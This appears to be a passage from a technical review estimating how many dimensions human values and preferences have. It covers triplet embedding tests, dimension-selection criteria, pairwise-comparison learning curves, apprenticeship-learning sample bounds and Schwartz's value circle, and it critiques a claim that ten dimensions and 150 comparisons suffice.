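*Estimating the perceived dimension of psychophysical stimuli using triplet accuracy* (Künstle, von Luxburg and Wichmann, 2022), a vision science paper, combines held-out prediction with a statistical test to estimate how many dimensions people perceive in stimuli such as colours and textures. The data are triplets, which are answers to questions of the form "Is A more similar to B or to C?" Ordinal embedding places each stimulus as a point in d-dimensional space so that the distances between points agree with as many answers as possible. An ideal-point model treats preferences in much the same way, with the resident's unseen ideal point in place of A.

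The researcher first fits embeddings with one dimension, two dimensions and so on, and measures the accuracy of each by ten-fold cross-validation, repeated on ten shuffles of the data. This gives 100 accuracies for each number of dimensions, d. A one-sided t test then checks whether d + 1 dimensions predict held-out triplets better than d. Because the 100 accuracies come from overlapping data, an ordinary t test would find significant gains too often, so Künstle and colleagues apply a correction that makes the required gain about three and a half times as large. They also tighten the significance threshold to allow for the number of tests. The estimate is the smallest d at which another dimension brings no significant gain.

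Künstle and colleagues ran 81 simulations with 20 to 100 stimuli, between one and eight true dimensions, three noise levels and three amounts of data. The test found the right number of dimensions in 73% of the simulations, and in 25 of the 27 with low noise. Every error was an underestimate. Errors were more common with noisy answers, few triplets or many true dimensions, and doubling the amount of data did not make up for doubling the noise.

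Künstle and colleagues then applied the test to human observers, for whom the true number of dimensions is unknown. For three people judging hues, it returned two dimensions, as the colour wheel would suggest. Eight people compared surfaces that differed only in slant, and the test returned one dimension for three people, two dimensions for four people and three dimensions for one person. Künstle and colleagues suggest that some observers used several cues, such as the size and density of the dots on the surface. In another experiment, three people judged distorted photographs that varied in three settings, but two of them needed only two dimensions. The number of properties an experimenter varies therefore does not reliably predict how many dimensions a person uses.

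For human values, the main limit is that the test gives only a lower bound on the number of dimensions. If it returned ten for a resident's choices, the true number could be ten or forty, so the result would count against a claim of three dimensions but would not confirm Zarncke's claim of about ten. Künstle and colleagues treat a best accuracy below 70% as a sign of too much noise, and the 74% ceiling of the town's first resident is only just above that. The test also needs a lot of data, because the algorithm has to locate every stimulus from scratch. They cite a rule of thumb of at least 2dn log₂ n triplets for n stimuli in d dimensions, or about 4,300 for forty stimuli in ten dimensions.

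Pooling many people would supply enough answers, but Künstle and colleagues warn that the resulting space may combine different people's criteria and so have more dimensions than any one person's. Such a space might describe how residents differ, but not how many considerations one resident weighs. They also think it is practically impossible to tell 50 dimensions from 60. Zarncke's thesis depends only on telling ten from a thousand, but a test that underestimates the number of dimensions could fail at that too.

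Adding one dimension at a time also risks stopping too early. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo, 2026) proves that for any D of at least 240, there are triplets that fit perfectly in D dimensions but hardly better than chance in any space with fewer than a certain fraction of D dimensions. A researcher who judged by fit to those triplets would see almost no gain from the second dimension and stop at one. The proof uses random answers, which no model could predict if they were held out, so a held-out test would correctly show no gain from adding dimensions. A milder version of the problem is more likely in practice. If ten dimensions matter about equally and data are scarce, the second may not improve prediction enough to pass the test, even though all ten together would predict much better. A researcher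 could guard against this by also comparing values of k that are far apart, such as 1 and 10.

Some later work on triplets takes the dimension as given. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) holds back 20% of its triplets for validation but sets the number of dimensions to match an earlier estimate from human data. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026), which studies points on a sphere, also treats the dimension as an input.

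### Three errors with yes-or-no answers

Researchers designed many of these methods for measurements such as test scores. Pairwise comparisons produce only ones and zeros, and treating these as measurements can create dimensions that don't exist. Suppose that residents differ only in how much weight they give to health. Three questions each set a healthier project against a prettier one, with the health advantage shrinking from one question to the next, and a 1 stands for choosing the healthier project:

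| | Large advantage | Medium advantage | Small advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resident 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Resident 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Resident 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One number per resident explains every answer, but the table has rank 3. With forty such questions and residents spread evenly between the extremes, the first four dimensions of the raw answers account for about 61%, 15%, 7% and 4% of the variance. In a shuffled table with a thousand residents, no dimension would account for more than about 5%, so parallel analysis would keep three dimensions, two of them spurious. Chen and Li point out that noisy answers have the same problem, because a low-rank table of log-odds generally doesn't produce a low-rank table of probabilities. The remedy is to factor the log-odds instead of the answers, as their model does.

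Working with log-odds helps only if the link function, the curve that turns a difference in utility into a probability, is right. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve. Suppose that one resident has log-odds of 1 and 2 on two questions and another has 2 and 4, which makes a table of rank 1. If both residents lose concentration on 10% of questions and answer those at random, the log-odds of their actual answers become 0.89 and 1.68 for the first resident and 1.68 and 2.65 for the second. The rows are no longer proportional, so the table has rank 2. With enough data, a researcher who used the plain logistic curve would find a second dimension caused entirely by lapses in concentration.

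The shape of the function from features to utility can distort the estimated number of dimensions in the same way. For example, the residents who differ only in their ideal library size need two dimensions in a model of weighted sums. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) lets each person's utility be any function of a few features of the options. In a model this flexible, the rank of the utility table can be much higher than the number of features people respond to.

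These two errors inflate k, but having too few answers from each person can hide real dimensions. In another set of Chen and Li's simulations, the third dimension varied less between people than the other two. With 500 people answering all 100 questions, JIC missed this weak dimension in 10 of 100 runs. When half the answers were missing at random, leaving about 50 per person, it missed the dimension in 98 runs. With 1,000 people, 200 questions and half the answers missing, it missed the dimension in 3 runs. But sparse data do not always lower the estimate. With 100 people, 100 questions and half the answers missing, JIC chose too many dimensions in every run. Researchers can check the direction of the error in their own study by simulating answers with a known k and the same pattern of missing answers.

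### Types of people

The methods so far assume that people can fall anywhere along a dimension. A mixture model instead assumes that there are a few types of people and that everyone of the same type has the same utilities. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, study a mixture model with a separate Bradley–Terry scale for each type. They found that grouping people directly by their answers works badly, because each person answers only a few of the possible questions. Grouping works better if the researcher first scores each option by how often a person chose it minus how often they rejected it, then groups people with similar scores. For forty projects, this replaces 780 mostly empty entries per resident, one per pair of projects, with 40 scores.

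The number of types can differ greatly from the number of dimensions. Negahban and colleagues note that a mixture of r types is a special case of a table with rank r, in which each person has a weight of 1 on their own type and 0 on the others. Subtracting the average person leaves at most r − 1 dimensions, and there may be far fewer. For example, eight types could sit at the corners of a cube, which has three dimensions, or at intervals along a single line. Residents spread evenly along one dimension don't form any types, but a mixture model with eight evenly spaced types would still capture all but 1/64 of the variance, and the estimated number of types would grow with more data.

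Survey data on the values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory could support a description in terms of either types of people or continuous dimensions. In *Latent Profile Analysis of Human Values*, Schmidt, Seddig and colleagues sorted respondents into types with two different algorithms. Eight types fit best under both, while earlier studies tended to choose fewer. The eight types had meaningful profiles and predicted several other facts about the respondents. A factor model of the same answers would instead give each respondent a position on a few continuous dimensions. Eight types are compatible with any number of dimensions from one to seven. For example, if the types lay in a plane, two dimensions would be enough to separate them.

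To choose between describing people as distinct types and describing them as varying continuously, a researcher can compare how well each description predicts answers withheld from fitting and check whether people's estimated weights form separate clusters. When each person gives few answers, errors in the estimated weights blur the gaps between clusters, so a smooth spread is weak evidence against types.

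A mixture can also describe a single respondent who switches between orderings, such as the resident who judges by health on some days and by learning on others. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for this kind of model using repeated choices by language models, with each pair shown in both orders and in several wordings.

### One questionnaire and three answers

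Chen and Li applied JIC to a personality questionnaire that the psychologist Hans Eysenck and colleagues had built to measure three traits: extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism. The data come from 824 women in Britain who each answered the same 79 yes-or-no questions. The questions are not pairwise comparisons, but the model of the log-odds is the same. Each added dimension brings a weight for every woman and a score for every question, or 903 numbers. AIC therefore adds 1,806 to the deviance for each dimension, JIC adds about 3,600 and BIC about 10,000:

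| k | Deviance | AIC | JIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63,263 | 65,069 | 66,864 | 73,272 |
| 2 | 57,683 | 61,295 | 64,884 | 77,700 |
| 3 | 53,883 | 59,301 | 64,684 | 83,909 |
| 4 | 51,225 | 58,449 | 65,627 | 91,259 |
| 5 | 48,812 | 57,842 | 66,814 | 98,855 |

Each rule selects the number of dimensions with the lowest value in its column. BIC selects one, because adding a second lowers the deviance by only 5,580, which is less than the penalty. JIC selects three, but narrowly, because the third lowers the deviance by 3,800 and the penalty is 3,600. AIC is still falling at five, the largest number Chen and Li tried, so it might have selected more. The deviance has no clear elbow, as it falls by 5,580, 3,800, 2,658 and 2,413 with each added dimension.

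Other evidence also supports three dimensions in this case. Eysenck designed the questionnaire to measure three traits, an earlier cross-validation study of the same data also found three dimensions, and each of the three that Chen and Li extracted corresponds closely to one of the intended traits. Studies of values rarely have a design like this to check against. Even here the number isn't quite settled, because the questions on psychoticism correlate with one another less strongly than those on the other traits, and some researchers have suggested that psychoticism consists of several dimensions.

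## How prediction improves with the number of comparisons

The learning curve is easiest to calculate when the researcher already knows every project's score on k features and has to learn only one resident's weights. If the resident always chooses the project with the higher utility and the researcher picks questions at random, the error on new questions falls in proportion to k/N, so the curve has no elbow. Noisy answers, well-chosen questions and unknown features each change this calculation, and all three are relevant to the proposed figure of 150.

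### Known features and random questions

With two features, each question has a line of indifference in the plane of possible weights, and the resident's answer shows which side of the line their weights lie on. The lines for N questions divide the plane into 2N sectors, and the N answers show which sector contains the resident's weights. If a new question's line doesn't pass through that sector, the earlier answers already determine the answer to the new question.

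A random new line crosses the resident's sector with probability 2/(N + 1) on average. This is nearly twice the figure for a sector of average width, because a wide sector is more likely to contain the resident's weights than a narrow one. When the line does cross, the researcher predicts the answer that matches the larger part of the sector, and is wrong a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives

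error = 1 / (2(N + 1)),

which is 25% after one question, 5% after nine and 0.5% after ninety-nine.

With more features the sectors become cones in k dimensions. Physicists have solved the problem for large k, because it is the same as training a perceptron, an artificial neuron that adds up weighted inputs and outputs only the sign of the total. Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, give the error of the best possible predictor when N is much larger than k:

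error ≈ 0.442 × k / N.

This predictor takes a vote among all the sets of weights that fit the answers so far. Picking one of those sets at random raises the constant to 0.625, and picking the set that fits the answers with the widest margin gives 0.5005. A worse method therefore shifts the curve without changing its shape. For ten features the best predictor's errors are:

| N | Error |
|---|---|
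| 50 | 8.8% |
| 100 | 4.4% |
| 150 | 2.9% |
| 300 | 1.5% |
| 600 | 0.7% |

These are slight overestimates, since Buhot and colleagues found that the error is somewhat lower when k is finite. Each doubling of N halves the error, so the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with no abrupt change at 150.

The same curve looks bent on linear axes, but where it bends depends on how far the horizontal axis extends. On a square plot with a vertical axis from 0 to 50% error, the curve's slope passes through 45 degrees at about 52 questions if the horizontal axis ends at 300, at about 94 if it ends at 1,000, and at about 149 if it ends at 2,500. The choice of axis range alone can therefore put an apparent elbow near 150 questions.

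Increasing the number of features stretches the curve horizontally. With a thousand features, a resident would have to answer 15,000 questions before the error fell to 2.9%. By the equations of Buhot and colleagues, accuracy after 150 answers would be only about 60% with a thousand features, compared with 97% with ten. Under these assumptions, a researcher could estimate the number of features, k, from how quickly the error falls, without looking for a bend in the curve.

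However, the calculation makes strong assumptions, including that the questions are spread evenly over all directions of feature space. If the healthier projects in the town also tended to be the more educational ones, most questions would depend on the sum of the two weights and few on the difference. The early answers would then be enough to predict most of the others, and prediction would improve slowly after that.

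### Why returns diminish for any number of dimensions

Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) proved in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning* that when questions are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the expected information in each new answer never increases. This holds whether the resident's values have two dimensions or two thousand.

Their approach also explains the k/N law without any geometry. For k known features, N questions allow at most

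2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, k − 1)]

different patterns of answers, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For two features this is 2N, the number of sectors in the plane. For ten features and 150 questions it is about 2⁴⁷, so the 150 answers together carry at most 47 bits of information. Another 150 questions raise the limit only to 56 bits. In general the total grows roughly as k log N, so a single new answer adds about k/N. A question that still carries little information is one whose answer the researcher can nearly always predict. More precisely, the best predictor's probability of error is at most half the expected information in bits.

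Prediction accuracy is known to jump suddenly in one case, where each weight can only be +1 or −1, as if a resident counted every feature as either good or bad and all of them as equally important. Baum and Lyuu (1991) proved in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* that with about 2.08 random questions per weight, it is very unlikely that any other set of weights fits the answers, so prediction becomes perfect. Their numerical results suggest that 1.5 questions per weight are enough. The proof is for a large number of weights, but as a rough guide, ten features would give an elbow in the learning curve at 15 to 21 questions, and an elbow at 150 questions would suggest between 72 and 100 features. If weights can vary continuously, the jump disappears, because some slightly different set of weights always fits too.

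### Noisy answers

When residents are inconsistent, log-loss is more convenient than the error rate. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual answer, averaged over questions. A model that always assigns 50% to each answer has a log-loss of 0.69. A perfect model of the town's first resident would still have a log-loss of about 0.58 on the choice between the clinic and the library, because the resident chooses the clinic only 73% of the time.

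For large N, fitting k weights raises the log-loss above that of a perfect model by about

k / (2N).

Each weight adds 1/(2N) to the excess, no matter how much its feature matters. An error in the weight of an influential feature harms prediction more, but the answers also determine that weight more precisely, and the two effects cancel. The same calculation produces the AIC's penalty of 2 per fitted number. For ten features, the excess is 0.10 at 50 questions, 0.033 at 150 and 0.017 at 300.

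Accuracy approaches its noise ceiling at the same rate, since a wrong estimate of a weight changes a prediction only when the resident is close to indifferent, and such answers are nearly random. If the features are independent and normally distributed, and the resident's choices are noisy enough to put the ceiling at 73%, accuracy with ten features is about 2.3 points below the ceiling at N = 150 and about 1.1 points below at N = 300. These differences are hard to measure in one person, because a standard error of one point would require about 2,000 more answers from the resident for testing alone.

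*Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm*, a 1991 technical report, analyses a perceptron with noisy examples. It reports that the best predictor's error is again lower than that of a standard randomised method by a factor that approaches √2 as the number of examples per dimension grows, so the best method's advantage is about the same with noise as without it.

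### Choosing the questions

A researcher who chooses each question based on the earlier answers can do much better than one who asks random questions, at least if the resident is consistent. With two features, the best next question is the one whose line halves the remaining sector. The error after N such questions is 1/2^(N+1), or about 0.1% after nine questions, compared with 5% for random questions. With k features, each question can at best halve the volume of the remaining region, and it takes about k − 1 of these halvings to halve the region's width. The error therefore falls exponentially in N/k. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) gives the example of an optician, who uses this kind of search to find one prescription among millions by asking "better or worse?"

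Jamieson and Nowak ask how many questions it takes to recover a person's full ranking under an ideal-point model in which the researcher knows the position of every option. They derive a lower bound by counting the rankings that the model allows. Bennett and Hays's formula gives 12,092,026 rankings for 100 options in two dimensions. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so identifying the person's ranking takes at least 24 questions. Without the model's restrictions, there are 100! possible rankings, and identifying one takes at least 525 questions.

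In one dimension, binary search reaches the lower bound. In two or more, some arrangements of the options can require at least A − 1 questions, but Jamieson and Nowak proved that the average number is only a constant multiple of d log A. Their algorithm takes the options in random order, compares each new one with those already ranked, and skips any question whose answer follows from earlier ones. When it reaches the jth option, the chance that earlier answers leave a given question open is of the order of 1/j². The jth option brings j − 1 possible questions, so it adds about 1/j of a question on average, times a constant that depends on d. Summed over all A options, this gives a total proportional to log A. After all A options are ranked, the chance that a further question is open is of the order of 1/A², so this chance falls exponentially with the number of questions asked.

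Asking about random pairs is a very inefficient way to find an exact ranking. With 100 options in two dimensions, a researcher would have to ask at least about 3,500 of the 4,950 possible questions, chosen at random, to have an even chance of determining the ranking. So many are needed because an exact ranking must get even the closest calls right, and random questions rarely include the few pairs that would settle them. Predicting most pairs correctly takes far fewer questions.

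Noise removes much of the advantage of choosing questions. In the Bradley–Terry model, the resident is almost indifferent on the questions that would split the remaining region evenly, so the answers to them are nearly random. Each answer adds only a limited amount of information about the weights, so the excess log-loss still falls as 1/N, although good questions reduce the constant factor. Errors unrelated to how close the options are, such as slips of the finger, do less damage because the researcher can ask again. Jamieson and Nowak also consider persistent errors, which the person would repeat if asked again. They show that on the order of d log² A questions are then enough to find a ranking that is probably close to the right one.

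A consistent resident and a researcher who chose the questions well would come closest to producing the elbow that Zarncke expects, because the error would then fall exponentially, and an exponential curve, unlike k/N, has a natural scale. For ten features, though, that scale is about ten questions, so the error would have halved more than fifteen times by the 150th question.

### Learning the features from many people

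Without scores for the projects, the researcher has to learn the features from the residents' answers as well. Park and colleagues proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons each person must answer is about

r × (1 + d₂/d₁),

where r is the rank of the table of utilities (the number of dimensions k, if the average resident's utilities count as one of them), d₂ is the number of options and d₁ is the number of people. The expression comes from counting unknowns. Each person has r weights and each option has r scores, which makes r(d₁ + d₂) numbers, and dividing these among d₁ people gives the formula. For forty projects and rank 10, it gives 50 comparisons each with ten residents, 14 with a hundred, and 10.4 with a thousand. The first ten are for locating the resident among the others, and no number of neighbours can make them unnecessary.

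The logarithmic factors are large in practice. Park and colleagues proved that their method works once the number of comparisons reaches the formula times log²(d₁ + d₂). With a thousand residents and forty projects, this factor is about 48, which raises the 10.4 comparisons to about 500, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Figures of 30, 150 and 400 would all fall between 10.4 and 500.

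Park and colleagues' guarantee also improves more slowly with extra data than the k/N law. The excess error falls as the square root of r(d₁ + d₂)/m, where m is the total number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. They proved that no method can do better in the worst case. The rate is slower partly because they limit the nuclear norm instead of the rank, so the guarantee has to cover tables that have many small dimensions as well as the large ones.

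### Dimensions that shrink gradually

If the dimensions become less important one after another without a break, the number that a researcher finds depends on the amount of data. Suppose the researcher knows the features, and leaving out the jth most important one raises the log-loss by b/j², where b is a constant. Including it costs 1/(2N), because the researcher has to estimate one more weight. It is worth including only if b/j² is greater than 1/(2N), or in other words if

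j < √(2bN).

The best number of dimensions for prediction therefore grows as the square root of N. If b is 1/3, the best number is 10 at 150 answers, 20 at 600 and 100 at 15,000. If a researcher stopped at 150 answers and reported ten dimensions, that number would depend on the size of the dataset as much as on the resident's values. If the importance fell as 1/j³ instead, the best number would grow as the cube root of N.

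The learning curve is also flatter in this case. When the model has J dimensions, the omitted dimensions add about b/J to the log-loss, and error in the estimated weights adds J/(2N). The sum is smallest when these two terms are equal, where it is √(2b/N). With b at 1/3, the excess log-loss falls from 0.067 at 150 answers to 0.033 at 600, compared with a fall from 0.033 to 0.008 when there are exactly ten dimensions. On logarithmic axes, the slope is −1/2 in the gradual case and −1 when the number of dimensions is fixed.

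That difference could serve as a test, but only with a good estimate of the noise ceiling. In the earlier example, the resident's accuracy is 2.3 points below the ceiling at 150 answers and 1.1 points below it at 300. If the researcher puts the ceiling one point too high, these gaps become 3.3 and 2.1 points, and the slope changes from about −1 to about −0.65. Ten equally important dimensions would then look much like an endless series of dimensions that decrease in importance.

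A scree plot of such a series can look low-dimensional. If the importance of the jth dimension is proportional to 1/j², the first dimension accounts for 61% of the variance and the next three for 15%, 7% and 4%. Twelve dimensions account for 95% and 61 account for 99%, although the series never ends. The commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* who expected a few components to dominate also wrote that the number needed for 95% of the variance "is not going to be that big." That could be right even if k had no true value. The same shares also appeared in the earlier example, where residents differed only in their concern for health and the researcher treated yes-or-no answers as measurements. A smooth decline therefore doesn't prove there are many dimensions either.

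### The figure of 150

Zarncke's figure of 150 comparisons for ten dimensions is 6.5 times k log k and 1.5 times k², where k is the number of dimensions. With known features and random questions, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is proportional to k. If 150 comparisons are enough to reach some accuracy with ten dimensions, about 300 should be enough with twenty. Zarncke's expressions give 390 (k log k) and 600 (k²).

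Both expressions occur in related problems. Jamieson and Nowak note that standard methods sort n options with about n log₂ n comparisons, and the number of pairs of n options grows as n². But n here is the number of options, which can be much larger than the number of dimensions. Learning a metric and an ideal point from one person takes at least 65 measurements, a number that does grow as k². But this minimum for recovering the model doesn't imply that the learning curve bends there.

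The figure of 20 billion samples for complex values comes from a theorem by Abbeel and Ng, which gives a sufficient number of trajectories. A learner may need far fewer, so the theorem can't show that learning a thousand features is hopeless.

In his post, Zarncke described his ε of 0.1 as a 10% tolerance of regret, but in the theorem ε is an absolute amount of total reward. The reward per step is at most 1, so the discounted total can reach 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 over the longer horizon. A tolerance of 0.1 is therefore 0.1% of the maximum. With a tolerance of 10% of the maximum, a thousand features need 2.1 million trajectories instead of 21 billion, and that number no longer depends on the horizon.

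Later work also removed most of the dependence on k. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved that it is enough to have

m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories, where ε′ is ε/3 if the algorithm makes no other approximations. The factor of k in front has gone. It was there because Abbeel and Ng combined the errors on all features. But they also assumed that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, and in that case the error in total reward can't exceed the largest error on any single feature. Syed and Schapire believed that the better count applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm too.

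| Bound | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 | 1.2 million | 212 million | 177 |
| Abbeel and Ng, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 | 120 million | 21.2 billion | 177 |
| Abbeel and Ng, ε = 10% of maximum reward | 12,000 | 2.1 million | 177 |
| Syed and Schapire, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 | 108 million | 191 million | 1.8 |

Under the later bound, a thousand features require less than twice as many trajectories as ten features do, so Zarncke's reduction by a factor of about 200 is mostly a result of how the earlier proof worked.

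In practice, even the smallest of these numbers is much too high. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, one for each region of the grid. With Zarncke's settings for the longer horizon, their formula gives about a billion trajectories, but the algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few. In a driving simulator with 15 features, it imitated each of five driving styles after one two-minute demonstration of it. The grid experiment does give the post some support. Only about a tenth of the regions carried reward, and the algorithm needed fewer trajectories when Abbeel and Ng specified which ones.

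Trajectory counts are a poor guide to comparison counts for a more basic reason. An algorithm that accumulates the same amount of each feature as the expert will earn the same reward whatever the expert's weights are, so it doesn't have to learn the weights. Abbeel and Ng point out that their algorithm may never recover the true reward function. But a researcher who wants to predict a resident's choice between two new projects has to learn the weights, or at least their ratios. This is why the error with random comparisons grows in proportion to k, even though Syed and Schapire's bound barely depends on k.

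The number of demonstrations needed can again depend on k when the learner has to search through possible reward functions. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* adapts Syed and Schapire's approach to single questions with demonstrated answers, and the adapted method needs a number of demonstrations that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. If each weight can take ten values, ten features give 10¹⁰ candidates and a thousand features give 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The logarithm is therefore 100 times larger with a thousand features than with ten, the same ratio as in the k/N law for comparisons.

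## Value surveys and political votes

The most widely cited psychological model of human values has two, ten or nineteen dimensions, depending on what one counts. Shalom Schwartz published it in 1992. He arranged ten basic values in a circle, in this order: universalism (concern for all people and for nature), self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition and benevolence (concern for the people one is close to). Neighbouring values serve similar motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, achievement is next to power because both serve the self, and opposite benevolence, which serves others.

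*Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) describes two axes that run through the circle of values. One runs between self-transcendence and self-enhancement, and the other between openness to change and conservation. The paper cites data from 80 nations that support the model. Most of these data come from ratings, not comparisons. For example, Schwartz proposed a set of 20 short items for the European Social Survey (2023), and respondents rate each item separately.

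### Ten values in two dimensions

Suppose that the ten values are evenly spaced, 36 degrees apart. Let a be the weight a resident gives to self-transcendence over self-enhancement, and b the weight the resident gives to openness over conservation. The importance of a value at angle θ, relative to the resident's average for all ten, is then

a cos θ + b sin θ.

Universalism is at 18 degrees and power is opposite it at 198. A resident with a = 1 and b = 0.5 gives universalism a score of 1.11, self-direction 0.99 and benevolence 0.80, with power lowest at −1.11. Two numbers determine all ten scores, so a table of residents by values has rank 2. The model is restrictive because two dimensions allow at most 90 of the 3.6 million possible rankings of ten values.

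The same plane can hold any number of values, because each one needs only its own angle. *The number of distinct basic values and their structure assessed by PVQ-40* (2012) reports 15 separately measurable values among 10,439 people in Poland. Universalism, for instance, split into protecting the environment and concern for society. Schwartz and colleagues then divided the circle into 19 values, and *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) assessed a questionnaire for them. *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* (Lee, Sneddon and colleagues, 2019) used forced choices instead of ratings in three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 participants. The results supported the 19 values and a new one, animal welfare.

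| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Axes of the map | 2 |
| Ends of the axes | 4 |
| Regions of the original circle | 10 |
| Separately measurable values in the Polish data | 15 |
| Values in the refined theory | 19 |
| Items in Schwartz's original survey | 57 |

None of these numbers is k, the number of latent dimensions needed to predict choices. The Polish figure comes from confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a structure specified in advance fits the data. Two values can count as distinct in such an analysis if their correlation is clearly below 1. In the two-dimensional model above, neighbouring values correlate at cos 36°, or 0.81, if the two weights are independent and have equal variance. All ten values could therefore count as distinct with only two dimensions.

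The circle doesn't prove that there are only two dimensions either. Researchers draw it with multidimensional scaling, which places two values close together if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. A common version uses only the order of the correlations. Suppose the correlation between two values is 0.2 if they are one step apart on the circle, 0 at two steps, −0.2 at three, −0.3 at four and −0.4 at five. This version would produce a perfect circle because correlation always falls with distance, yet the correlations have nine dimensions. The first two account for 47% of the variance, and the other seven account for between 6% and 9% each.

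### Choosing between values

Schwartz's theory is about priorities, but the usual questionnaires don't ask people to compare values directly. Researchers infer the priorities by subtracting each person's average rating. In *On the relative importance of personal values*, Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues (2015) tested whether direct comparisons give the same results. Participants in Germany, Brazil, Spain and Israel saw two of the ten values at a time and indicated how much more important one was than the other. An earlier working paper, *Computerized Paired Comparison of Values (CPCV)*, reports a total of 1,097 participants, each of whom answered all 45 possible comparisons. They also filled in one of Schwartz's rating questionnaires, and the researchers found support for Schwartz's circle of values with both methods.

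That result shows that the circle is not unique to rating scales. In *Measuring Value Choices*, Jacoby (2011) used a 2006 US election survey to study a separate question, whether individuals answer such comparisons consistently. Respondents saw every possible set of three from five values (freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality) and marked the most and least important in each set. Each response implies three pairwise comparisons, so the ten sets gave three answers for each of the ten pairs of values.

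Of the 1,000 people in the survey, 812 completed all ten sets. Jacoby called a person fully consistent on a pair if they favoured the same value all three times. Someone answering at random would be fully consistent on 2.5 of the ten pairs on average. In the survey, 83.5% of respondents were fully consistent on at least five pairs. The most common number was six, and nobody was fully consistent on all ten. If the three answers to a pair are independent, full consistency on six of the ten pairs implies a noise ceiling of at most about 84%.

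For each pair, Jacoby then took the value that a respondent chose at least twice and checked these choices for cycles. Slightly under 70% of respondents had none, so their choices gave a complete ranking of the five values. Random choices on the ten pairs would do so only about 12% of the time. The figures were higher in a similar survey from 2005, where 93% of respondents were fully consistent on at least five pairs, 13% were fully consistent on all ten, and almost 88% had no cycles. The two surveys used the same method and similar values, so the amount of noise in value choices is not a fixed property of people.

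After the election, 652 respondents ranked the same five values directly. The median correlation between a person's ranking and their earlier choices was 0.70. With five values and no ties, a correlation of 0.70 means that one value moved two places and eight of the ten pairs kept their order. But 80 people had negative correlations, and for six of them the two orders were almost exact opposites. Jacoby attributes most of the negative correlations to measurement error, because changes in people's political views between the two interviews explained very little.

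### What comparisons leave out

Pairwise comparisons cannot show whether one person cares more about everything than another, because choices depend only on differences between utilities. Centring, which subtracts a person's average rating from each of their ratings, removes the same information. Suppose one resident rates health 6 and learning 5, and another rates them 3 and 2. After centring, both have 0.5 for health and −0.5 for learning.

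After centring, ten values have at most nine dimensions, so a comparison of ten abstract values couldn't confirm Zarncke's estimate of ten dimensions even if that estimate were correct. Jacoby's five values have at most four. His scores count how many other values each value beat, so they always add up to ten, and any four of them determine the fifth.

The dimension lost through centring may only reflect some people's habit of ticking higher numbers, in which case removing it makes the data cleaner. But if some people really do have stronger values overall, centring removes a true difference between them. That difference wouldn't help predict which of two values a person prefers, but it might help predict whether they would give up an evening to act on either.

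Centring also creates negative correlations. If p values vary equally and each person's scores add up to zero, the average correlation between two different values must be

−1 / (p − 1).

This average correlation is −1 for two values, −0.25 for five and −0.11 for ten. It holds even if the original ratings were unrelated, because a person who scores above their own average on one value must score below it on at least one other. Some of the apparent conflict between values is therefore arithmetic, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which values conflict. In the perfect circle example, the average correlation is also −0.11, but neighbours correlate at 0.2 and opposites at −0.4, and this pattern is what supports Schwartz's theory.

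### Similar meanings

The circle might also come from what the words mean. Someone who thinks "wealth" and "ambition" mean nearly the same thing will probably rate them alike, whatever motives lie behind the ratings. In seven studies, Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues asked 1,086 participants in Britain and Brazil to judge how similar values were in meaning instead of how important they were.

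In the first study, 109 students rated the similarity of 16 values in all 120 pairs. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues turned the average ratings into a two-dimensional map and measured its stress, the mismatch between the ratings and the distances on the map. The stress was 0.14, well below the recommended maximum of 0.24 for 16 points. They then rotated and resized the map to match Schwartz's circle as closely as possible, and the fit was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. When other participants compared the ten broad values, the fit was 0.89 in Britain and 0.92 in Brazil.

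The result changed in another study with a different task, in which 129 people sorted all 57 of Schwartz's items into as many piles as they liked. The fit to the circle fell to 0.49, and the map had one wide dimension, with social values at one end and personal values at the other. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues suggest that some participants made only a few piles, which would hide finer distinctions.

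In the last study, 152 people arranged the 57 items on a screen by similarity and also rated their importance. The two maps matched fairly well, with a fit of 0.74, and Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues conclude that meaning and motivation are distinct but closely aligned. The agreement makes the circle harder to interpret as evidence about choices, since a researcher can recover most of it without asking people what they care about. It is also weak evidence about the number of dimensions, because participants could use only the two dimensions of the screen, and the maps in the other studies were two-dimensional by design.

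### Types of people in the European Social Survey

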